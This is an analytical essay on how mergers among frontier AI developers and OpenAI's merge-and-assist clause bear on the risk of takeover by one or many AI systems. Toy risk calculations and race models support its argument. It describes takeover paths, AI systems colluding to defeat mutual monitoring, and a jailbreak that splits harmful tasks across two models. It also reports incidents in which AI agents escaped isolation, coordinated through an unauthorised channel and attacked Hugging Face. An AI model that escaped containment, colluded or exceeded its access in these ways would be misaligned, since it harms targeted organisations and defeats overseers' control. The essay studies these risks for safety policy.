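# Mergers and merge-and-assist promises among AI developers, and the risk of takeover by one AI system or by many

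## Two kinds of AI takeover and why the number of developers matters

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training such a model costs so much that only a few well-funded organisations attempt it. Their number could fall if two developers merge, one buys another, one drops out, or a government orders several to work as one. Consolidation is any change that leaves fewer independent frontier developers. A promise can also lead to consolidation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it once certain conditions were met. Such a promise is called a merge-and-assist clause.

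The usual safety argument for consolidation is that it reduces racing, in which developers give up safety effort or time to arrive before a rival. A developer can use part of its lead over the next developer for testing and repair without losing first place, but a lead of only a month leaves little time for this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, and competition between developers or states in an AI race tied for the highest expected severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is well short of a takeover. They also ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and its estimated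 chance of causing catastrophic harm, unlike that of racing, stayed above 10% in the scenario with pragmatic safeguards. Having fewer developers might therefore reduce the risk from racing but increase the risk from centralised power.

People who fear an AI takeover fear different events. In a single-system takeover, one misaligned AI system, counting all its copies, gains control that humans cannot reverse. In a many-system takeover, humans lose control through the combined actions of several AI systems, which may collude, fight or compete, with no one system in charge. A merger between developers can make one of these less likely and the other more likely.

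### One system takes control

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The best-known account of how one could end up in charge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared humanity's prospects with those of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks the case into separate theses:

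1. *Superpower.* A superintelligent system would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, humans included, under its control.
2. *Orthogonality.* How capable a system is does not settle what it is ultimately trying to achieve. Great intelligence can serve almost any final goal.
3. *Instrumental convergence.* Very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

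Together these describe a system with the means to take control and, for a wide range of goals, a reason to do so even without hostility. It is debatable how strong that reason would be in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system in this way, but add that the outcome depends on the particular system and the constraints on it.

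An AI system with the means and motive to take over could still fail if someone else can intervene. To succeed, it would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition. A system that used this advantage fully would create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had earlier called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external. The agency need not be a machine or be bad, but if it were misaligned, nobody would be left who could correct it.

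Whether a system has a decisive strategic advantage depends on how strong its rivals are. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough to dominate today's. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may also have to be safe from every later attack. An AI system that would overwhelm a world whose next-best AI is two years behind might have no decisive advantage if two other developers are running systems of nearly equal strength. The number of developers, and how far apart their systems are in strength, therefore matter to Bostrom's argument.

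When Katja Grace (2014) opened this part of the book to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a very large lead in productivity might not be enough for a takeover. A project with a budget of a billion dollars could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources successfully. But he thought an abrupt change in which resources matter could produce a decisive advantage. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what counted, a company could go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%.

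Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Sceptics replied that disease and local rebels were largely responsible. Daniel Kokotajlo, joining the thread some years later, answered that an AI could enlist human factions too, so its takeover might look from outside like a world war between people. His point about how a takeover could happen is fair, and it weakens Christiano's comparison of budgets, since the conquerors' own resources were tiny. But the outcome still depends on how fast AI capability grows. If it grows steadily and visibly, developers close behind the leader have systems that could help contain a bad one. If one system jumps ahead in a few weeks, the others may be no help.

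### Many systems take control, with none in charge

Takeover by many systems comes in two forms, and consolidation bears on them differently.

In one kind of AI takeover, several misaligned systems act together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. Collusion is the main danger in this kind of takeover because many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to check another. Those plans rely on the two systems having different objectives, and the check is worthless if both systems can achieve their goals more easily by covering for each other. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies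 of how robust such plans would be.

AI systems can also do things in combination that none of them does alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues, published in 2024, in which a person tried to get AI models to write vulnerable computer code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Combining Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards removed, succeeded 43% of the time. The person could send the difficult harmless steps to Claude and the easy harmful steps to Llama. The result shows that testing each model by itself can miss what a combination can do, though it is not evidence of AI systems conspiring, because a human did the organising. The two models came from different developers, and neither developer could have found the problem by examining its own model.

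In the other form, every system does more or less what its owner asks, and competition between the owners pushes humans aside. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes this in a series of stories. ("Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers, "unipolar" a world with one.) In the main story, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. Companies that automate their decisions close deals faster, and the others fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, in construction, materials, utilities and robotics. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, so regulators and courts cannot easily show harm. Board members are no longer sure whether their companies serve people or merely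 appease them. By the time it is clear that the web's aims do not include human survival, people depend on it too heavily to shut it down, and it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need.

Critch then retold the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business, and governments do demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries relax theirs. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it keeps its direction even if one participant is diverted, and that it doesn't much matter who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade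 the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold one person back. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would leave the process intact, because the pressure to produce would keep the others going.

A sceptic will ask why software that truly served a company's shareholders would let them starve, when it could tell the board that food was running short. One answer is that the board may no longer make time for such reports. A board that insists on regular consultations with its automated management loses business to a board that does not, so it waives them, and the software complies. All the boards would prefer that everyone slow down, but none of them can arrange it. This explains a gradual loss of supervision better than it explains the final catastrophe, in which obedient systems would have to do nothing while their owners died. Critch's stories do not really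 settle the matter, because he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, which makes them misaligned to some degree from early on.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a version that does not need any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and wages have made up around 60% of its output for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control. The constant need for human labour and cognition also gives people influence, but its importance is hard to see because nobody has lived without it. If AI replaces people in these roles, money and influence no longer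 flow to people by default. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so can neglect their citizens.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose to firms that hand those decisions to AI, and states that rely on human soldiers and planners lose ground to states that use AI instead. People also cannot count on one institution to protect them from another. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to rely on the state for income while it no longer needs their labor or taxes.

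The argument does not establish that the transition would become irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing over authority is not yet permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such scenarios commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt. Still, competitive pressure is common enough that it takes little evidence to expect it here.

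Capable agents have handled such pressure badly in some small-scale tests. Hammond and colleagues report a test of 15 language models that had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In a simulation of eight nations run by AI agents, all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available. These were models from 2024 or earlier playing simplified games, and newer ones may do better. Even if they do, AI systems that each serve their own principal faithfully can still produce a disaster between them, as people do. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each system is not enough.

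### What changes when there is one developer fewer

Suppose there are three frontier developers and two of them merge. Three things happen that matter for takeover.

A merger reduces racing. The merged developer no longer has to fear being beaten by its former rival, and if the two together are further ahead of the remaining developer, they have more time to spend on safety. If they choose to spend it that way, which the merger does not compel them to do, each system they build should be less likely to be misaligned. How much less likely depends on how close the remaining developer is and what it expects to gain by winning. Economists have tried to represent these factors in formal models of races.

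A merger also leaves fewer independent chances of producing a misaligned system. With three separate training efforts, something can go wrong in any of them, and if a single misaligned system is enough for a takeover, each effort adds to the danger. Merging therefore reduces this risk even if it makes nobody more careful.

But a merger also leaves fewer rivals able to stop a bad system. If one developer's system turns out to be misaligned, other developers' systems may detect it, defend against it, or keep its advantage from becoming decisive. The merged company has one such system instead of two. A rival protects against a bad system only if it is strong enough and willing to intervene. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations that are covering the earth with factories divide the planet into three sectors rather than fight, so having several of them does not help anyone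 else.

All of this concerns the number of developers, which is easy to confuse with the number of AI systems. A developer can train several models, and each model can run as millions of copies. Hammond and colleagues observe that cheap copying spreads the cost of training. Deployers are the companies, governments and individuals who put those copies to work. A merger reduces the number of developers by one, but the number of deployers need not change, and the number of copies may go up. The merged company may keep both models in use, or retire one and move its customers to the other.

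This matters most for the form of takeover in which owners compete and humans lose out. The firms in Critch's production web and the states in *Gradual Disempowerment* are mainly deployers, and they would go on competing even if they all rented their AI from the same company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places much of the management of gradual loss of control downstream of developers, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. A merged developer could in principle ease this competition by restricting what its customers may automate, which would be easier if they had no other supplier. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's concept and commented on it as tkgilbert, argued for looking at the structure of the whole market, including whether there are monopolies, rather than at what particular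 firms may do. On that view a merger could matter a good deal, but its effect would depend on what the monopolist did with its position.

Having fewer underlying models also makes systems more similar. Hammond and colleagues suggest that similar agents may predict one another more easily, and some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. This could prevent conflict between systems, but it could equally make collusion easier. Similarity also brings correlated failures, in which several systems go wrong together because they share methods, data or origin. A person watching may not notice because, as Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains, a failure common to all the agents can look exactly like agreement among them.

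### An illustration with numbers

A toy calculation shows how these effects oppose each other. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates for real developers. In it, each developer has one system, and each system has a probability *p* = 10% of being misaligned, independently of the others. A sound system is one that is not misaligned.

Suppose first that a single misaligned system is enough to cause disaster, and that each developer's system independently has a 90% chance of being aligned. With three developers, the chance that all the systems are aligned is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the risk of disaster is 27.1%. With two developers, the risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A merger that takes the number of developers from three to two therefore cuts the risk by about 30%, even if the remaining developers race just as hard.

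Now assume instead that one aligned system is enough to stop the misaligned ones, so that disaster requires all of them to be misaligned. The risk is then 0.1³, or 0.1%, with three developers and 0.1², or 1%, with two, so the same merger makes disaster ten times as likely. Less racing could make up for this by lowering *p*, but *p* would have to fall by more than two thirds, from 10% to about 3.2%, to bring *p*² back down to 0.1%.

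Misalignment is probably not independent across companies that use similar methods and data. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of a shared cause, in which case a single 10% draw determines whether all the systems are misaligned. Otherwise, each system has its own 10% draw, as before. Each system still has a 10% chance of being misaligned, but the risk is now the average of 10% and the risk under independence.

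| Developers | Any one suffices, independent | All must fail, independent | Any one suffices, half shared | All must fail, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.05% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The merger still moves the risk in the same direction in each case, but by less. The larger change is that rivals give much less protection. With three developers and a rule that all must fail, the shared cause raises the risk from 0.1% to 5.05%, because half the time a fault in one system is a fault in every system. A merger that leaves two developers raises it only to 5.5%, because the lost rival would probably have failed with the others. Reducing *p* to about 9.2% would be enough to bring the risk back to 5.05%, and a modest easing of the race might achieve that.

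Whether a merger raises or lowers the overall risk therefore depends on whether other systems can stop the first bad one. With *p* held at 10% and under independence, going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 8.1 percentage points if rivals cannot stop a bad system and raises it by 0.9 points if they can. That merger therefore lowers the overall risk unless one is more than 90% confident that rivals can stop a bad system. Going from two developers to one lowers the risk by 9 points in the first case and raises it by 9 in the second, so the break-even confidence drops to 50%. Both thresholds are the same with the half-shared cause. The last merger is much harder to justify than the one before it because it removes the only remaining rival that could stop a bad system.

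The calculation assumes that a sound rival's victory does no harm, though a struggle between two very capable systems could itself be a catastrophe. It also counts only harms that involve a misaligned system, so it omits conflict between obedient ones. If *p* were zero, every figure in the table would be zero, even if many armies and companies were using these systems against one another.

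## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, the company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

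The promise follows from OpenAI's mission, which the company said it would consider fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, and that it will avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The promise is harder to reconcile with these two commitments, because a company that hands its resources to the leading project gives up its own place at the cutting edge and makes that project much stronger.

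### The wording, phrase by phrase

OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether the conditions hold, so the decision falls by default to its own leadership, who have the most to lose from deciding that they do.

"Value-aligned" describes the project, so it most naturally means that the people running it share OpenAI's aims. It could also mean that the AI they are building has the right goals. The difference matters because well-meaning people can train a misaligned system. Evidence about people's aims is easy to find but not very informative. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they are building AI for the benefit of humanity. Evidence about the system's goals would have to come from testing the system, which the rival would have to allow.

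"Safety-conscious" is an easy standard to meet, since a developer can care about safety and still be bad at it. OpenAI also did not limit the promise to rivals that are safer than itself. The obvious evidence is a developer's safety policies and its record of incidents, and several developers have had incidents recently. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Perhaps none of these developers is "safety-conscious" in a strict sense, though all of them are in a loose one.

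"Comes close to building AGI before we do" could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is still far away, or that the rival is likely to finish first even though both are close. Only the second reading would require OpenAI to stop competing in a neck-and-neck race, where the pressure to cut safety work is greatest. The evidence for judging how close a rival is would include its unreleased models, its computing power and the results of its latest training runs, most of which it keeps secret.

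The example trigger is less precise than it looks. OpenAI wrote that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success, so a 60% forecast would not strictly oblige it to act. It did not say whose forecast counts, whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely, or whether the forecast should assume that OpenAI keeps competing. Two developers could each have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, and if both had made this promise, each might have to assist the other.

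"Stop competing" could mean anything from ending the largest training runs to closing the whole business. A company could stop training frontier models but still sell the ones it has, keeping its revenue and most of its staff. It could also stop selling products that compete with the leader's but continue its research, which would do little to slow the race.

OpenAI did not define "start assisting" either, and it did not promise a merger. The name "merge and assist" appears in accounts of the internal debate, while Not For Private Gain calls the promise "stop-and-assist". A merger would put both developers under one management. Assistance could mean much less, such as lending engineers for a year, and would leave OpenAI able to start competing again.

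### From the Microsoft deal to the 2026 principles

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drawing on internal memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary of the article, Amodei had argued for the clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, little more than a year after OpenAI made the promise, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger under the clause. An investor with a large stake in OpenAI's commercial success could therefore block the fullest way of keeping the promise.

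Amodei's notes are one participant's record, and he now runs a direct competitor. As Tech Brew describes it, the veto covers only mergers, so OpenAI might still have been free to assist a rival without merging. It is unclear whether the veto is still in force. The article does not describe OpenAI using the clause to help a rival, and insiders told the magazine that the charter no longer guides the company. The board did approach Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, but the companies did not merge.

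The clause nearly lost its formal standing. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring plan that did not mention readopting the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated changes to it. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the original nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the corporation would publish the charter, which the memorandum describes as setting out the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The condition announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is slightly stronger because it requires the corporation to use those principles.

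Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that OpenAI thereby recommitted itself to the clause, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the charter "one of the key concessions". But it adds that the promise does not legally bind the corporation, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The promise may still be enforceable indirectly. The San Francisco Superior Court can hear disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end that agreement alone. But an attorney general who went to court would have to show that OpenAI had neglected a principle with no fixed trigger and no defined duty. A judge seems very unlikely to order OpenAI to hand over its computing power on that basis. The agreement also requires the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to the Attorney General for a change to the corporation's mission,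 but it lists neither requirement for a change to the charter.

The rules for deciding to stand down would depend on whether it counts as a safety decision. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the nonprofit must approve what they do. On other matters, they may weigh profits. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two, as Not For Private Gain noted in 2026. The two boards also have mostly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, counts only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who are not also on the corporation's board. One of them is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

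On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026) observed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they contain no promise to step aside for another developer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gave general reasons for revising the company's positions: the future is very unpredictable, OpenAI must be ready to change its mind as it learns, and it is a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. As an example of a past mistake, he cited OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model.

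Altman did not explain why the assist clause is missing, but his view of power suggests one reason. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. Desmarais also quotes a post on Altman's personal blog that compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have it. Someone who believes this would object on principle to pooling two developers' resources in one project. The same belief also suits a company that would prefer not to stand down. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) similarly suggests that the principles as a whole could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

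The closest thing to the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could slow several developers at once without reducing their number. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger it, and it wouldn't require any developer to stop competing.

The new principles did not formally replace the charter. OpenAI said in June 2026 that "five core principles", meaning Altman's, guided its work (OpenAI, 2026), although its agreements with the two states give that role to the charter. The coalition Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the charter, including the assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website. It asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stood by the clause, and to describe how it would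 carry it out. OpenAI had not yet published that report.

Some people were already arguing in March 2026 that the trigger had been met. Altman's later statements strengthen their argument about timing. According to Not For Private Gain, he said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI is that close, a rival with models of similar strength probably has a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years. But Altman's forecast also lets OpenAI reply that no rival will get there first, and OpenAI can deny that any particular rival is value-aligned. Only the timing part of the test is close to checkable, and timing alone is not enough to show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

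### Whether a developer that is behind would stop

The clause relies on a developer recognising that it has fallen behind. It would have to compare its own models, which it can examine, with a rival's, which it mostly sees only after release. OpenAI has had trouble keeping track of its own systems. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that they were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Judging the goals of a competitor's unreleased system would be much harder.

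OpenAI would also have to want to stop competing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. Participants, matched in pairs, chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

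The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The data supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, other things being equal (coefficients of 0.640, p = 0.001, and 0.607, p = 0.002).

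The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 in one full model (p = 0.048) and by 0.238 in the other (p = 0.113). These estimates imply that a player one step behind had about 34% or 27% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, and barely. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the relevant coefficients add up to +0.17 or +0.21, so being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

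The players also had no option like the one in the charter, since they could not leave the race, join forces or share the winner's reward. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned AI system could harm everyone, which ought to make a losing developer more willing to stop. But developers, unlike the players, have employees and investors to answer to. The experiment gives reason to doubt that losing alone makes developers more cautious, but it does not predict what OpenAI would do.

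How people respond to opponents may be more useful for designing a clause. If people cut corners partly because they see a rival doing so, a leader that is visibly careful could make the trailing developer more careful too. OpenAI's clause puts all the obligations on the trailing developer. It might work better if the leader had to act first, such as by slowing down or opening its safety testing to inspection.

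### What it would hand over, and who might object

If OpenAI decided that a rival met the conditions, the easiest help to give would be safety methods for testing models, monitoring them and correcting faults. OpenAI could share many of these and still keep them, and the rival could use them at once. But OpenAI does not need to stop competing to share them, and the charter separately commits it to promoting the wide adoption of safety research.

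Computing power matters more because only one developer can use a given chip at a time. Giving OpenAI's chips to the leader would stop OpenAI from using them to compete and could allow a great deal of testing, but the leader could also use them to train a larger model. Unless the two developers agree on how the chips will be used, the assistance might bring AGI months closer and eliminate the extra time it was meant to provide. OpenAI might also need consent from its suppliers and data centres before another developer could take over its contracts.

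OpenAI cannot simply transfer its staff to a rival. Researchers could refuse to move, join a third developer or start their own company, and then the number of competitors might not fall. Those who did move would bring skills as useful for building stronger models as for making them safe.

If OpenAI shared its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work, the leader could use OpenAI's model as an independent check on its own. This would be valuable if the two models did not share the same faults. The leader could also use OpenAI's model to improve its own system, but the two would then be more alike. Each additional copy of the weights would also give thieves another opportunity to steal them. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, including AGI since the restructuring, so a rival might also worry about what Microsoft could do with technology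 the rival developed with OpenAI.

The leader might refuse help. It would have to let a competitor's staff near its most valuable secrets, possibly in return for help it did not think it needed. If the leader were Anthropic, Amodei might be reluctant to accept OpenAI's help, even though he pressed hardest for the clause. He wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Competition law is another deterrent. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that consumers have sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

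OpenAI's investors would have even more reason to object. After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of the company and the nonprofit held 26%, with employees and other investors holding the rest (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). All of them would lose money if OpenAI stopped competing, including the nonprofit, whose shares were worth nearly $200 billion in 2026. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

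Shareholders have some power to resist. A two-thirds vote can dismiss directors of the corporation, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shares, about nine tenths of the stock outside the nonprofit would have to vote together, but a plan to hand the business to a competitor might unite that many. The nonprofit could appoint replacements, so it could probably win a long fight if its own board stayed committed. A stock market listing would bring in more shareholders with no interest in the charter. *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety, but the company is reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner.

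Lévesque compares OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concludes that financial interests eventually prevail whatever a company's legal structure. OpenAI's recent conduct is a partial exception. The head of the nonprofit's safety committee testified that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, and that nobody objected. But this is weak evidence that the committee could make OpenAI stop competing, which would be a far greater sacrifice than delaying a product.

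### The effect on each kind of takeover

If the clause worked, there would be one fewer developer, with the same opposing effects as after any merger. Unlike in other mergers, OpenAI would choose which project survives and add its own resources to it shortly before AGI, so the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI chose well.

The earlier toy calculation can be extended to show how much the choice matters. Take two developers. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's system is misaligned, *b* the chance that the other developer's system is, and *q* the chance that a sound system could stop a misaligned one. Treat the two systems as independent, and suppose that the assistance itself does not change *a*. If the developer behind drops out, the risk of disaster is simply *a*. This is lower than the risk with both of them racing when

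(1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*) × *b* > *q* × *a* × (1 − *b*).

The left side is the danger removed when a developer drops out, which is that only the dropout's system is misaligned and the leader cannot stop it. The right side is the protection lost, which matters when only the leader's system is misaligned and the dropout could have stopped it.

If both systems have a 10% chance of being misaligned, the break-even value of *q* is 50%, as before. Suppose OpenAI first tests the leader's system, using a test that catches half of misaligned systems and wrongly fails 5% of aligned ones. A system that passes still has about a 5.5% chance of being misaligned, so dropping out helps as long as *q* is below about 66%. If OpenAI instead judges the project by its stated values and picks one whose system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, dropping out helps only if *q* is below about 31%. Even an imperfect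 test of the system therefore makes the clause noticeably safer, but if OpenAI relies on a mistaken impression of the people, dropping out can be worse than continuing to race.

These figures leave out the assistance, which could raise or lower the risk of takeover by a single system. If the leader uses the extra computing power and the longer lead for safety work, *a* falls. If it uses them to build a stronger system sooner, it would be easier for a misaligned system to gain a decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI placed no conditions on how a rival could use its help, so the effect on this risk depends on the leader's character.

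The figures are also for a race between only two developers. If OpenAI dropped out, the leader would still be competing with Google, Meta, SpaceX and others, so the clause would do less good than its wording suggests. Formal models of races give some idea of how much one departure changes. The remaining developers would also provide some protection against a bad system, which would make a mistake easier to survive.

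The clause does less to prevent takeover by many systems. It could reduce the danger of different developers' systems colluding or fighting, since one fewer developer would be running systems of its own. But systems from a single developer can also coordinate. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unauthorised channel and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. An enlarged project with twice the computing power could run more such agents, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice them coordinating.

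The clause would also do little about the gradual form of takeover, since the businesses that now rent OpenAI's models could rent the leader's instead. OpenAI did not promise to press the leader to limit what those customers may automate.

### What a workable clause would specify

A better clause would have a trigger that someone other than OpenAI could check. Outside evaluators with access to both developers' unreleased models could decide whether a rival's system had reached a set level on agreed tasks. A forecast of AGI could supplement those tests but should not replace them. The clause would also need a rule for near-ties. For example, if two developers were within a few months of each other, both might have to pause while the evaluators compared their safety evidence.

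The same evaluators should test the system OpenAI would be helping to build. "Value-aligned" would then mean meeting two requirements, one for the organisation's legal duties and ownership and one for its models' behaviour. Passing would not prove that a system is safe, as the 5.5% in the example shows, so OpenAI should give its assistance in stages. It could first share safety methods and testers, then computing power, reserved at first for safety work, with outside auditors checking how the leader used it. It would transfer model weights and most of its staff last, if at all.

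OpenAI should also be able to change its mind. A small independent group could keep OpenAI's best existing models and enough computing power to continue testing the leader's system, with the right to publish a warning and withdraw help. This would preserve part of the protection that a rival provides without continuing the race. That protection would weaken within a year or so, because models that stop improving would become less useful as a check.

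Finally, the parties would have to settle the financial and legal terms in advance. OpenAI could put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, obtain written waivers from Microsoft and other large investors, and define stopping as a safety decision on which directors must ignore profits. It could offer shareholders and employees a stake in the leader so that they would not lose everything if it stopped. The leader would also need to sign, accepting the inspections and agreeing to slow down once its rival had stopped. These terms are much easier to negotiate while nobody knows who will be ahead. A developer that already expects to win has little reason to accept the inspections, and its rivals' investors have a great deal to lose.

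## Economic models of an AI race with fewer developers

If a developer leaves the race, through a merger or a merge-and-assist promise like OpenAI's, the remaining developers may slow down. How much they slow depends on what each gains from speed and what it would lose in a catastrophe. Economists study such choices with game theory, specifying what each developer wants and looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so the models are more useful for finding which assumptions decide the answer than for forecasting real risks.

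### Safety levels, enmity and extra teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early and widely cited model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

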